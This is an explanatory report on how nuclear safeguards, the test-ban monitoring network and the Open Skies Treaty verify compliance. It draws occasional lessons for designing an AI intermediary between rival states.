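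Cameras record the places where material could move, and radiation detectors at doorways register anything radioactive that passes through. Some instruments send encrypted data directly to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Together these devices preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where an item has been since inspectors last verified it. In June 2026, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors returning to Iran would first check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact, as Kelly reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

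A broken seal does not prove theft, because a worker may have snapped it by accident or cut it in an emergency. But inspectors have to measure the material again whenever a seal is broken. Where remeasuring would be difficult, they usually apply two independent devices, so that the record stays continuous if one fails.

These measures help with the 230 kg problem. The accounts can't show whether 8 kg has gone missing from a year's flow, but a camera and a detector at the only exit may show that nobody carried plutonium out. This works only if the inspectors know about every exit, which is one reason they check the building against its design.

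More frequent balances help more directly. The plant in the example handles about 135 kg of plutonium in one week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.35 kg. The smallest loss that the test can reliably detect falls to 3.29 × 1.35, or about 4.4 kg, so it would probably detect the sudden removal of 8 kg.

That calculation overstates how well the method works because it ignores the error in measuring the material inside the plant at the start and end of each week. That error doesn't shrink when the period is shorter. Lyman also points out that a full inventory takes about a week, so an operator who took one every week would have no time to produce anything. In practice, operators estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant runs.

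Slow theft is also hard to detect. Someone who wanted 8 kg in a year could take about 150 grams a week, far below the weekly alarm level. Adding up the weekly results helps if their errors are random and partly cancel. But if a badly calibrated instrument causes the same error every week, the errors add up too, and the uncertainty is back at 70 kg by the end of the year.

The Thorp reprocessing plant in England had frequent balances of this kind. In 2001 its operator and the European inspectorate called the system fully operational. Then a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and according to Lyman nobody noticed for eight months. The plant's accountants were the first to see that the figures looked wrong, but by then the loss had reached more than 20 significant quantities. The plutonium was still inside the building, but a theft of the same amount would have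 gone unnoticed for just as long.

### What inspectors do on a visit

Operators usually stop the plant once a year, clean it out and list all their nuclear material. Inspectors arrive at the same time to check the list. They count items, weigh containers and measure radiation to identify the type of material inside. They also send small samples to a laboratory for more exact analysis. To test the operator's instruments, they may ask the staff to measure a standard whose composition the agency knows. Between annual checks, inspectors make shorter visits to meet the detection goals.

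Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they check a random sample. Suppose a store holds 200 drums with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg could empty four of them. The inspectors would have to check 105 drums to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty one. If 150 drums still had intact seals from the previous year, the inspectors could concentrate on the other 50.

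The thief could instead take 40 grams from every drum. Each drum would then be short by only 2 per cent, which a quick radiation reading might miss. Inspectors therefore run quick checks on many items to find missing drums, and precisely analyse a few to find small shortfalls.

For most of the Cold War, the agency based its yearly conclusion on this work, and a state passed if its declared material was where the state said it was.

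### Iraq

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel stores at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. They accounted for the declared fuel and reported no diversion.

Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium in secret by several methods. The largest effort used electromagnetic separators, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter atoms land in a different place from the heavier ones. Few foreign experts expected to find this method, because the United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors did not visit.

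After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq much wider powers than any safeguards agreement provides, and within months they uncovered the programme. They also learned that, after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had begun a plan to recover highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The war interrupted the plan before Iraq had extracted any of the uranium.

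The earlier inspections were designed to check that Iraq's declared fuel was still there, and it was. The inspectors had tested the correctness of Iraq's declaration but had done little to test its completeness.

The law was only part of the problem, because Iraq was already obliged to report the material it was hiding. A comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. But routine inspections took place at agreed points in declared plants. The agency could demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed some reason to suspect a particular place, and routine inspections were unlikely to provide one.

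For anyone designing an AI intermediary, Iraq is the clearest warning in the nuclear record about undeclared systems.

### From correctness to completeness

Within a few years, the agency's safeguards also had to give assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities, a new principle that Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994) described in a report for the US Department of Energy. In 1993 the agency began a reform known as Programme 93+2. The agency split the reform proposals into those it could adopt under existing agreements and those that needed new legal powers.

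Environmental sampling could start under the existing agreements. Plants that process uranium or plutonium release tiny particles, which settle on walls, machines and clothing and are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with ultraclean cotton cloths and send them to laboratories that can measure the isotopes in individual particles. If a state says that its plant enriches uranium to 4 per cent and a cloth picks up particles enriched to 60 per cent, the state has to explain the difference. In North Korea in 1992, analysis of samples contradicted the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated.

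Swipe sampling is so sensitive that inspectors could contaminate the evidence themselves. They work in pairs, and only one of them touches the sampling cloth. Before entering a site, they may swipe their own hands and clothes so a laboratory can tell whether a suspicious particle came from the building or from the team's last visit.

Sampling still requires access to the right building or its surroundings. Inspectors could in principle look for traces across a whole region, but the agency cannot ask to do this until its Board of Governors has approved the technique and procedures.

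The new legal powers came in the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also visit places beyond the usual measuring points, normally with 24 hours' notice. A larger declaration gives them more chances to find a contradiction, because a state that hides an enrichment plant may also have to hide the workshop that makes its parts, the source of its uranium and the research behind it.

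The protocol is voluntary. A state can refuse it and still meet its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the governments with the most to hide have the least reason to accept it. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that even in states that accept the protocol, the extra authority did not ensure that inspectors would find every undeclared activity at an undeclared place.

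The agency also changed how it evaluates evidence. *Detecting Nuclear Material Diversion At The State-level* (Norman and Baute, 2021), written from inside the agency, notes that the standard agreement bases the technical conclusion on the material balance for each area of each plant. Analysts now also look at the country as a whole. They work out the plausible routes by which it could obtain enough material for a bomb, then direct inspections at the steps on those routes. One route might start with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue through secret reprocessing at a declared plant and end in an undeclared workshop. By the agency's definition, this analysis covers what a state could do and excludes any judgement of what it intends.

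### The yearly conclusion and the scale of the work

The agency's conclusions about a state now depend on the access the state allows. If a state has a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. For other states with comprehensive agreements, it concludes at most that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities.

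According to a summary of the agency's statement for 2025 by the Egyptian news outlet El Balad, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of those also had Additional Protocols. The agency drew the broader conclusion, its fullest assurance, for 75 of the 138, and was still evaluating whether the other 63 had undeclared material or activities. It first drew this conclusion for a state more than 25 years ago, but still draws it for well under half of the states it inspects.

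The IAEA drew no conclusion for 11 states. These states have little or no nuclear material and still use an old form of agreement that exempts them from most checks. The IAEA has said that the limits in that agreement no longer allow it to reach a conclusion about them. Withholding a conclusion in such cases is a useful practice for any verifier to copy, because a body that has to choose between "complies" and "does not comply" will be tempted to pass states it has hardly examined.

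Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks in 2025 at more than 1,400 plants and other locations, or about two per location. In 2024, they carried out slightly more than 3,000 at over 1,300 locations, according to the IAEA. The checks are spread unevenly, since a reprocessing plant takes far more work than a hospital store. In an older fact sheet, the IAEA complained that its funding had not kept pace with demand, and the number of locations has grown since then.

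These numbers measure effort, and outsiders have less information for judging results. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), a Washington think tank, compared the agency's implementation reports over the years. The report for 2000 assessed how far inspections had met the goals for quantity and timeliness. Later reports included less and less of this information and more about spending.

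### Who decides that a state has broken its agreement

The inspectorate measures, analyses and reports, but it can't formally find a state in non-compliance. Under Article XII of the agency's Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member governments, decides whether a breach has occurred. If so, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

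The staff still make judgements, such as where to set an alarm level and whether a government's explanation for a particle found on a cloth is credible. In a 2025 IAEA statement, the Director General reported the agency's conclusion that three places in Iran had been part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s. Reaching that conclusion took much more than reading instruments. He left it to the Board to say whether Iran had broken its agreement.

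Inspectors don't have to prove that a state is building a bomb, because the definition of diversion covers the removal of material for nuclear weapons "or for purposes unknown". If a large enough quantity is missing and the state can't explain where it went, that is serious in itself. A delegation agreement could similarly treat an unexplained gap in a log as a breach, even if no one can show that a machine acted alone.

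The Board can also act when evidence is missing. In June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance and separately found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Without the second kind of finding, a state could avoid censure by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

The Security Council may then demand access, impose sanctions or do nothing. Any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution and so protect an ally from penalties that the technical evidence might justify. A formal finding doesn't restore access either. A year after the Board's decision, France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained in a statement that Iran's highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement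 with Iran*, 2026).

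## How does the test-ban monitoring network work, and what does it leave to governments?

IAEA inspectors can learn little about a site if the government keeps them out. A nuclear explosion is easier to monitor from outside, because it shakes the ground in other countries and may leak radioactive gas that drifts across borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO in Vienna coordinates the sensors used to detect them and sends the data to its member states.

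The sensors form the International Monitoring System, which will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete. CTBTO (2026) reported in February that 307 were certified, meaning they had met its technical requirements.

### What the stations detect

The system uses four kinds of station, backed by 16 laboratories that analyse radioactive samples.

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations pick up |
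|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground, mainly from underground explosions |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air that is too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, radioactive gases |

Fifty of the seismic stations send data to Vienna continuously, and the other 120 send it on request. Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels very far in water. Different types of station can detect the same event, so an underwater explosion, for example, might also register on seismometers.

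Each station belongs to the state that hosts it, and a local institution runs it under a contract with the CTBTO. According to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, every station adds a digital signature to its data, and devices on the equipment housings detect tampering. A host that altered its recordings would risk being found out. The host could still stop sending data, as Russia's stations did in 2019.

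### From a station to every member state

When the ground shakes somewhere in Asia, computers at the International Data Centre in Vienna first examine each station's recording separately. When they find a signal, they measure when it arrived, how strong it was and which direction it came from. They then work out which signals from different stations came from the same event. The waves reach nearby stations first, so the computers look for the place and time of origin that best fit all the arrival times.

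CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* describes three lists of events that computers produce automatically. The first comes out within an hour, and the computers use it to choose which of the 120 auxiliary stations to request more data from. The second list, which comes out within four hours, includes that additional data. The third comes out within six hours and includes any data that arrived late.

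Analysts then review every event on the third list, which no person has checked before. They remove events that never happened, separate pairs that the computers merged, and search for events the computers missed. Only about half the events survive this review and meet the criteria for the next list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The bulletin is supposed to appear within two days once the treaty is in force. So far, the target for routine bulletins has been ten days.

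The bulletin has listed between 34,000 and 39,000 events in most years since 2009, or about a hundred a day. Member states can download it along with the raw recordings. More than a hundred countries have a national data centre connected to the network, often at an earthquake institute, and the CTBTO provides software and training to governments that lack the expertise to run one. A small country can therefore examine the same recordings as the United States, which it cannot do with American satellite photographs.

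### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Depth is the simplest clue to whether a seismic event was an earthquake or an explosion. Many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can drill to place a bomb, so a very deep event must be natural.

For shallower events, seismologists compare different kinds of wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other. The explosion therefore produces strong P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock, and weaker S-waves, which shake it from side to side. An earthquake usually does the reverse. A station in South Korea recorded both patterns from the same region, with large P-waves from North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and large S-waves from an earthquake in 2002.

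P-waves and S-waves are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior. Other seismic waves travel along its surface. Seismologists calculate one magnitude from the body waves and another from the surface waves. An explosion usually has a smaller surface-wave magnitude than an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude. This comparison is useful at long range, since the CTBTO calculates body-wave magnitude from stations more than 2,000 kilometres away.

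After the analysts finish, a computer applies these tests to the bulletin. It scores each event on depth, on the ratio of the two magnitudes and, where there are ocean recordings, on those too. A score above zero on any test screens the event out as natural or otherwise non-nuclear. The passing mark has to be strict, because one wrong score could clear a real explosion. For that reason, the member states' technical working group left the comparison of P-waves and S-waves out of the screening, although the computer still calculates it.

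Villagrán, Mialle and Graham reviewed 25 years of results in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* and estimated that the screening usually clears only about 32 per cent of events. Another 35 per cent are below magnitude 3.5, too small for the system to test, and 19 per cent lack the necessary data. The remaining 14 per cent go through at least one test without being cleared. With 36,000 events a year, that is about 5,000, or 14 a day.

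Almost all of those 5,000 must be earthquakes, mine blasts or other harmless events whose measurements were not clear enough to pass the screening tests. The tests work much better on large events. Villagrán and colleagues found that the share screened out rises from about 45 per cent to 95 per cent as magnitude increases. But governments still do not get a short list of suspicious events from Vienna.

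Seismic data alone cannot show that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough chemical explosion shakes the ground in much the same way. The network also needs to detect radioactive material from the explosion. The rock around an underground test traps most of this material, but xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, can seep out through cracks. Radionuclide stations sample the air, and if they find radioactive xenon, analysts use weather records to trace the air back to where it may have come from.

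### The North Korean tests

The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. The largest took place on 3 September 2017, at 03:30 Universal Time. The first automatic detection used 36 seismic stations and put the magnitude at 5.8 (CTBTO, 2017). The CTBTO later revised this to 6.1. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, the increase of 0.3 doubled the estimated size of the ground movement.

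When the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, made a statement on 3 September 2017, more than 100 stations were contributing to the analysis, which placed the event in the area of North Korea's test site. He still called it "an unusual seismic event" and discussed what it would mean "if confirmed" (CTBTO, 2017). National institutes could go further. The Norwegian institute NORSAR, in *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, called it a nuclear test and estimated its yield at 250 kilotons of TNT, based on signals that had taken 11 minutes to travel 7,360 kilometres.

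The third test, on 12 February 2013, produced the best evidence from radioactive gas. Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations recorded the test, but for weeks the radionuclide stations found nothing significant. Then, on 8 and 9 April, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two forms of xenon, xenon-133 and xenon-131m, and a Russian station at Ussuriysk detected lower levels.

Analysts can use the ratio of two xenon isotopes to estimate when the fission took place, if they assume a starting mixture. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity in about five days and xenon-131m in about twelve, so once the gas has separated from the other debris, the ratio of xenon-133 to xenon-131m halves roughly every nine days. Scientists at JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, found that the ratio fitted the date of the February explosion, 55 days before the first detection.

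Reactors also use fission and can release xenon. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) therefore described the finding in *Current topics* as "not clear proof of a nuclear explosion", while noting how well it matched the seismic evidence. Both kinds of instrument were needed, because the xenon detectors showed that fission had occurred, the seismometers showed that there had been an explosion, and the matching dates and locations made it very likely that these were the same event.

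A Canadian station at Yellowknife detected xenon-133 two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, but no station detected any after the 2009 test, according to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK nuclear test*. The CTBTO stated in 2016 that an explosion can be classified as nuclear only once stations detect matching radioactivity. By that standard, the network alone never showed that the 2009 explosion was nuclear. This mattered little at the time because North Korea said the explosion was nuclear.

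North Korea used a known site and wanted the world to notice its tests, so it is an easier case than a state that tests in secret and denies it. The tests are still good evidence that the sensors work. In 2006, when the network was only partly built, 22 stations detected a fairly small explosion, and 61 stations detected the 2009 test. The CTBTO says the system can now identify events consistent with nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

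### The judgement that governments kept

Zerbo's caution followed from the treaty. Its protocol (CTBTO, 2023) requires the data centre to analyse events for all parties, but final judgements about what an event was "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". The staff can report that a magnitude-6.1 event occurred at a shallow depth near a known test site. The member states decide whether it was a nuclear test and whether a government has broken its commitments.

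The CTBTO gives governments less help than the IAEA, which issues yearly conclusions. Because the CTBTO's staff don't judge whether an event was a nuclear test, an accused state will find it harder to dismiss them as partisan. But members have no common finding to rely on when the evidence is weak, as with the alleged Chinese test of June 2020.

The protocol also lets governments choose how to analyse the data. A state can give the data centre its own screening rules, and the centre must apply them regularly and automatically at no charge. The state can also ask the centre to install software the state has written, or to help analyse a particular event using extra data the state provides. The results count as that state's work rather than the organisation's. A government can therefore set a low threshold for suspicion without persuading others to accept it.

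Members seem to want the CTBTO's measurements more than its opinion of which events look natural. Villagrán and colleagues counted 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin, but only 15 to the version that omits events screened out by computer. Members may distrust the screening, or some may not know how to use the shorter bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues point out that the CTBTO's training courses for national data centres don't cover screening.

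An AI intermediary could borrow the idea of separate screening rules. If two states disagreed about how quickly an officer can approve a strike and still have considered it, the system could test the same records against each state's limit and report both results. But CTBTO members can check the centre's work because they all have the raw recordings. Rival states would use an AI intermediary because they refused to show each other their raw records, so neither could repeat the analysis.

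### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists had been working on this arrangement for twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Experts from East and West had already met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect secret tests, but their governments could not agree on on-site inspections, which Britain and the United States wanted and the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for spying. The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 therefore banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but not underground.

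In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could exchange seismic data. Its members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries, including Sweden, which had proposed the group. They wrote reports and also ran a series of international trials, using stations and data centres that their own institutions paid for.

The first trial took place in 1984. Console's *The GSE Story* reports that countries mainly exchanged measurements taken from their recordings, such as the time a wave arrived. This kept the amount of data small, but each country had to trust the others to read their own instruments correctly and report every signal. In 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the recordings themselves. The group agreed the next year to try this in a second trial, which gave scientists in other countries a chance to repeat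 the measurements.

A third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist who was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence, credited its work with making seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies (Ringdal 1996). The diplomats had instructions, published by the Acronym Institute, to take the group's work into account. They could see a working version of the seismic network before agreeing to rely on it, and they modelled the other three networks on it.

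The group succeeded partly because governments gave it long mandates and let the scientists choose their own leaders. Its limited task also helped, because a Soviet and an American seismologist could agree on the best format for a recording without agreeing on whether either country should stop testing. Engineers from rival states could similarly start work on an AI intermediary by testing it on invented military logs, well before their governments were ready to sign an agreement.

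Working together on the science did not settle the politics, however. In a report to the Conference on Disarmament in the early 1990s, the group listed 32 countries whose experts had presented research. The list included seven of the nine states that now keep the treaty from entering into force: the United States, Russia (listed as the Soviet Union), China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Egypt. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

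### A treaty that is not in force

The treaty names 44 countries that had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats negotiated it, and all of them must ratify it before it takes effect. Thirty-five have done so. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remains a signatory. Until the treaty takes effect, the CTBTO is legally a preparatory commission, and it operates the network in the meantime.

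If the treaty entered into force, its members could follow up on a suspicious signal. One state could ask another to explain an event, and the other would have to answer within 48 hours. It could also request an on-site inspection, based on data from the network, its own satellites and other national technical means, or both. The CTBTO's Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 member states would have to vote in favour.

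Up to 40 inspectors could then search an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension. None could come from the requesting or inspected state. Within 25 days the team would send the council a progress report, and the inspection would continue unless a majority of all members voted to stop it. An inspection would therefore be easier to block at the start, when 22 members could prevent it by withholding their votes, than once it was under way, when stopping it would take 26 votes.

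The network can locate a suspected test closely enough to guide inspectors. For North Korea's test in January 2016, analysts narrowed the location to 214 square kilometres, according to CTBTO's *January 2016 DPRK nuclear test*. But no state can request an on-site inspection today, so the CTBTO has no right to send inspectors even if a seismic signal is ambiguous and no radioactive gas escapes.

### The Russian stations that went silent

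On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five people. Outside experts concluded that Russia had been testing a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. Two days after the explosion, some of Russia's seven radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reported that only two were transmitting by 13 August and two more had resumed by 20 August.

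Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the Middlebury Institute, calculated the odds that five stations would fail independently within days of one another. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, described his result as "extraordinarily unlikely". The calculation makes coincidence a poor explanation, but it doesn't identify the common cause. Either a fault in a shared communications system or an order from Moscow could cut off data from several stations at once.

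Other evidence makes an order more plausible. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) pointed out that Russia's Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. The ministry also had a motive, since the mix of radioactive particles might have helped foreign analysts work out the engine's design. Russia's weather service later named four radioactive substances it found in a nearby city. They confirmed that the accident involved fission, but according to Pollack they revealed little else.

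The silence did not hide a nuclear test, and Russia used this in its defence. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development and that sending data was "strictly voluntary". His first point raises a real difficulty, because sensors installed to detect nuclear tests can also expose other military secrets, and a host state may then want to turn them off. His second relied on the treaty not being in force. If Russia ratified the treaty again and it entered into force, Russia would have to provide data from its stations, but it would still control them.

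## How did Open Skies give every party the same pictures?

The test-ban network depends on stations run by the monitored states, whereas the Open Skies Treaty let states fly their own cameras over one another's territory, from Vancouver to Vladivostok. The treaty had no neutral inspectorate, so national crews flew the missions and national analysts studied the photographs. Only the equipment was neutral. The parties examined and approved it together, and any party could obtain the pictures it took.

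President Dwight Eisenhower first proposed mutual overflights in July 1955. The Soviet Union refused, claiming that the United States would use them for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiating in February 1990. By the time ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002, and its membership grew to 34 states.

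### One flight from start to finish

Each country had to accept a fixed number of flights a year. The Government of Canada's text of the *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) sets this quota at 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and two for Portugal. A country could make no more flights than it had to accept, and at most half that number over any one country. The United States and Russia could therefore each fly over the other up to 21 times a year.

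If Germany wanted to photograph army bases in western Russia, it had to notify Russia at least 72 hours before its team arrived and inform every other party at the same time. Russia then had 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and say whether it would insist on supplying the aircraft. The notice included the approximate length of the flight but not the route.

The German team submitted its flight plan only after landing in Russia. The route could include any point in the country, however secret. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, on limited grounds such as bad weather or a closed airfield. If the two sides still disagreed after eight hours, Germany could cancel the flight without it counting against its quota. Otherwise the aircraft could take off 24 hours after the team had submitted the plan, and the team had to finish within 96 hours of its arrival.

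Russia would therefore have known about four days ahead that a flight was coming, but would have learned the route only about a day ahead. A day is enough time to move a missile launcher into a shed but not to move an army division, so the flights were better suited to finding large forces than small objects.

Russian escorts would have flown with the team, including one for each station where the crew operated the sensors. The aircraft had to fly directly between the agreed points without circling, and nobody could transmit pictures from it. After the flight, both sides watched the crew seal the film in containers, and each could send officials to the laboratory where the other developed it. Some aircraft carried twin cameras that produced two original negatives. The side that had not supplied the aircraft chose which negative to keep, so the supplier could not prepare a doctored one for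 it. If there was only one negative, the observing state kept the original and the host could have a copy.

The observing state then sent all the other parties a report signed by both sides, and any of them could order copies of the pictures. A government that altered a photograph would have risked being exposed by a rival with its own copy.

### Why the parties limited and tested the cameras

The treaty limited photographs and video to a ground resolution of 30 centimetres, so objects closer together than that would blur into one. The limits were 50 centimetres for infrared scanners, which detect heat, and three metres for radar, which works in darkness and through cloud. Richter (2020) notes in *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty*, a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, that nobody had yet introduced the infrared and radar systems.

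At a resolution of 30 centimetres, an analyst can distinguish a battle tank from other armoured vehicles and one type of missile from another. According to Richter, the sensors cannot pick up radio and radar emissions or reveal a weapon's guidance software. The resolution cap therefore let states count each other's forces while protecting some of their more sensitive secrets. Sensors also had to be commercially available to every party, so a rich country could not use a camera that its neighbours could not buy.

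An aircraft gets sharper pictures by flying lower, so limiting the camera alone would not have been enough. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres resolves about 15 centimetres from 1,500 metres. Each camera therefore needed a minimum operating height, which the parties established through joint certification.

Under the treaty annexes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, a state with a new type of observation aircraft invited the others to examine it. Normally up to 40 people could take part, with no more than four from any one country. They had three eight-hour periods to inspect the aircraft on the ground, and the owner had to open compartments and remove panels where necessary to show them the sensors.

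The aircraft then flew over a calibration target made of black and white bars of different widths. The examiners could work out the camera's resolution from that height by seeing which bars remained distinct on the negative. They analysed the results with the aircraft's owner and wrote a joint report. If they disagreed, the aircraft could not fly missions until they had resolved the issue. States that did not take part had no right to reject the conclusions.

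Only one aircraft of each type needed certification, and a state might later have added equipment to another, so the host could also inspect the actual aircraft before each mission. The treaty banned equipment for intercepting electronic signals, and a host that still worried about hidden receivers could insist that the visitors use the host's aircraft instead.

A host that supplied the aircraft might fit it with poor cameras. The treaty therefore required a host's aircraft to carry sensors at the maximum permitted capability, while a visitor's could be anything up to the limit. The visitors could inspect the host's sensors and ask to fly over a calibration target. Rivals that jointly vetted an AI intermediary would similarly worry that it might collect too much information or have been made to miss things.

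Joint approval also let each party cause delays, as it had with the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. When Russia wanted to replace film with digital cameras, the United States blocked approval in 2018 but reversed its decision late that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Richter reports another long American delay over Russian digital cameras in 2013.

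### What shared pictures added to secret ones

Most of America's European allies had no reconnaissance satellites, according to two Hamburg researchers cited by The Moscow Times (2021). Open Skies let them gather evidence themselves instead of relying on Washington. Nine countries shared a set of camera equipment, and others joined their allies' flights or hired an aircraft.

Countries with good satellites also benefited, because they could show Open Skies pictures to others. *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that secrecy usually prevents countries from sharing satellite photographs. An Open Skies photograph revealed no secrets about the camera, because the other side had already inspected it.

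Richter considers joint data collection one of the treaty's most important advantages because it meant nobody could dispute the data's authenticity. This is a strong argument that the pictures were genuine, but the parties could still disagree about what they meant. A photograph of tanks near a border doesn't show whether they are there for an exercise or an invasion. The observing government also chose the route, so its suspicions influenced what was photographed.

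Western countries relied on the flights most when relations were bad. Between March and July 2014, after Russia had seized Crimea, they made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine. In December 2018, after a naval clash between Russia and Ukraine near the Kerch Strait, the United States flew over Ukraine. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* describes this flight as "extraordinary", a technical term for a flight outside the routine ones. Such missions could supply evidence and show support for Ukraine, but they did not end the fighting in the country's east.

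### The record and the disputes

The parties made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020, about 500 of them over Russia and Belarus. In 2019 the United States made 18 flights over Russia, and Russia made seven over the United States. A commission of all the parties met in Vienna to deal with disagreements, and it settled some of them. In 2016, for example, Russia dropped a minimum altitude it had imposed over Chechnya. But the commission could act only by consensus, so a state accused of breaking the treaty could block any finding against itself.

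A long dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish mission flew back and forth over it for several hours, and Russia had to close the airspace to other traffic. The treaty allowed flights of up to 5,000 kilometres from the airfield near Moscow that served western Russia, and set no separate limit for Kaliningrad. Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank, acknowledged that flights could still reach any particular point in the territory.

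Even under the limit, a 500-kilometre flight could in theory photograph 50,000 square kilometres, more than three times the area of Kaliningrad. The treaty allowed cameras to cover the ground up to 50 kilometres on each side of the aircraft. Cloud and slanting views would reduce that area considerably, and a short route left fewer chances to examine a site from several angles. Richter thought enough observation remained possible for the treaty to serve its purpose, but he also thought Russia had no right to change the rules alone.

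The dispute over Georgia depended on whether two of its breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, were countries. Under the treaty, aircraft had to stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state that was not a party. Russia had recognised both regions as independent in 2008, and from 2010 it applied the rule to its borders with them. Georgia, which was a party and regarded both regions as its own territory, banned Russian observation flights in 2012.

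The restriction hid little, because cameras could see into the strip from outside, but accepting it could look like accepting Russia's claim about the regions. The quarrel eventually affected all the parties. They failed to agree on quotas for 2018, and no regular flights took place that year, according to Davis's chapter *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

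In 2017 the United States answered Russia's restrictions by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrawing overnight accommodation at two air bases that Russian crews used. Russia responded by reducing the number of airfields open to American observation aircraft. In September 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian team fly over a large military exercise. Russia cited flight safety and said the United States had turned down an alternative time. Turkey, a NATO member, had refused a Russian flight near its border with Syria in 2016.

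### Why the United States and Russia left

On 21 May 2020, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association, he said Russian violations had made continued participation "untenable". He cited Kaliningrad, the Georgian border and the refused flight, and alleged that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. American officials also argued that their satellites took better pictures.

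Russia had made one concession that February by allowing a 505-kilometre flight over Kaliningrad. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, called it "a very slightly longer flight", in remarks quoted by the Arms Control Association, and said Russia still treated its obligations as something like guidelines. This was the better American argument, because the restrictions withheld little information from observers, but other parties could hardly rely on a treaty whose limits one member changed when it chose.

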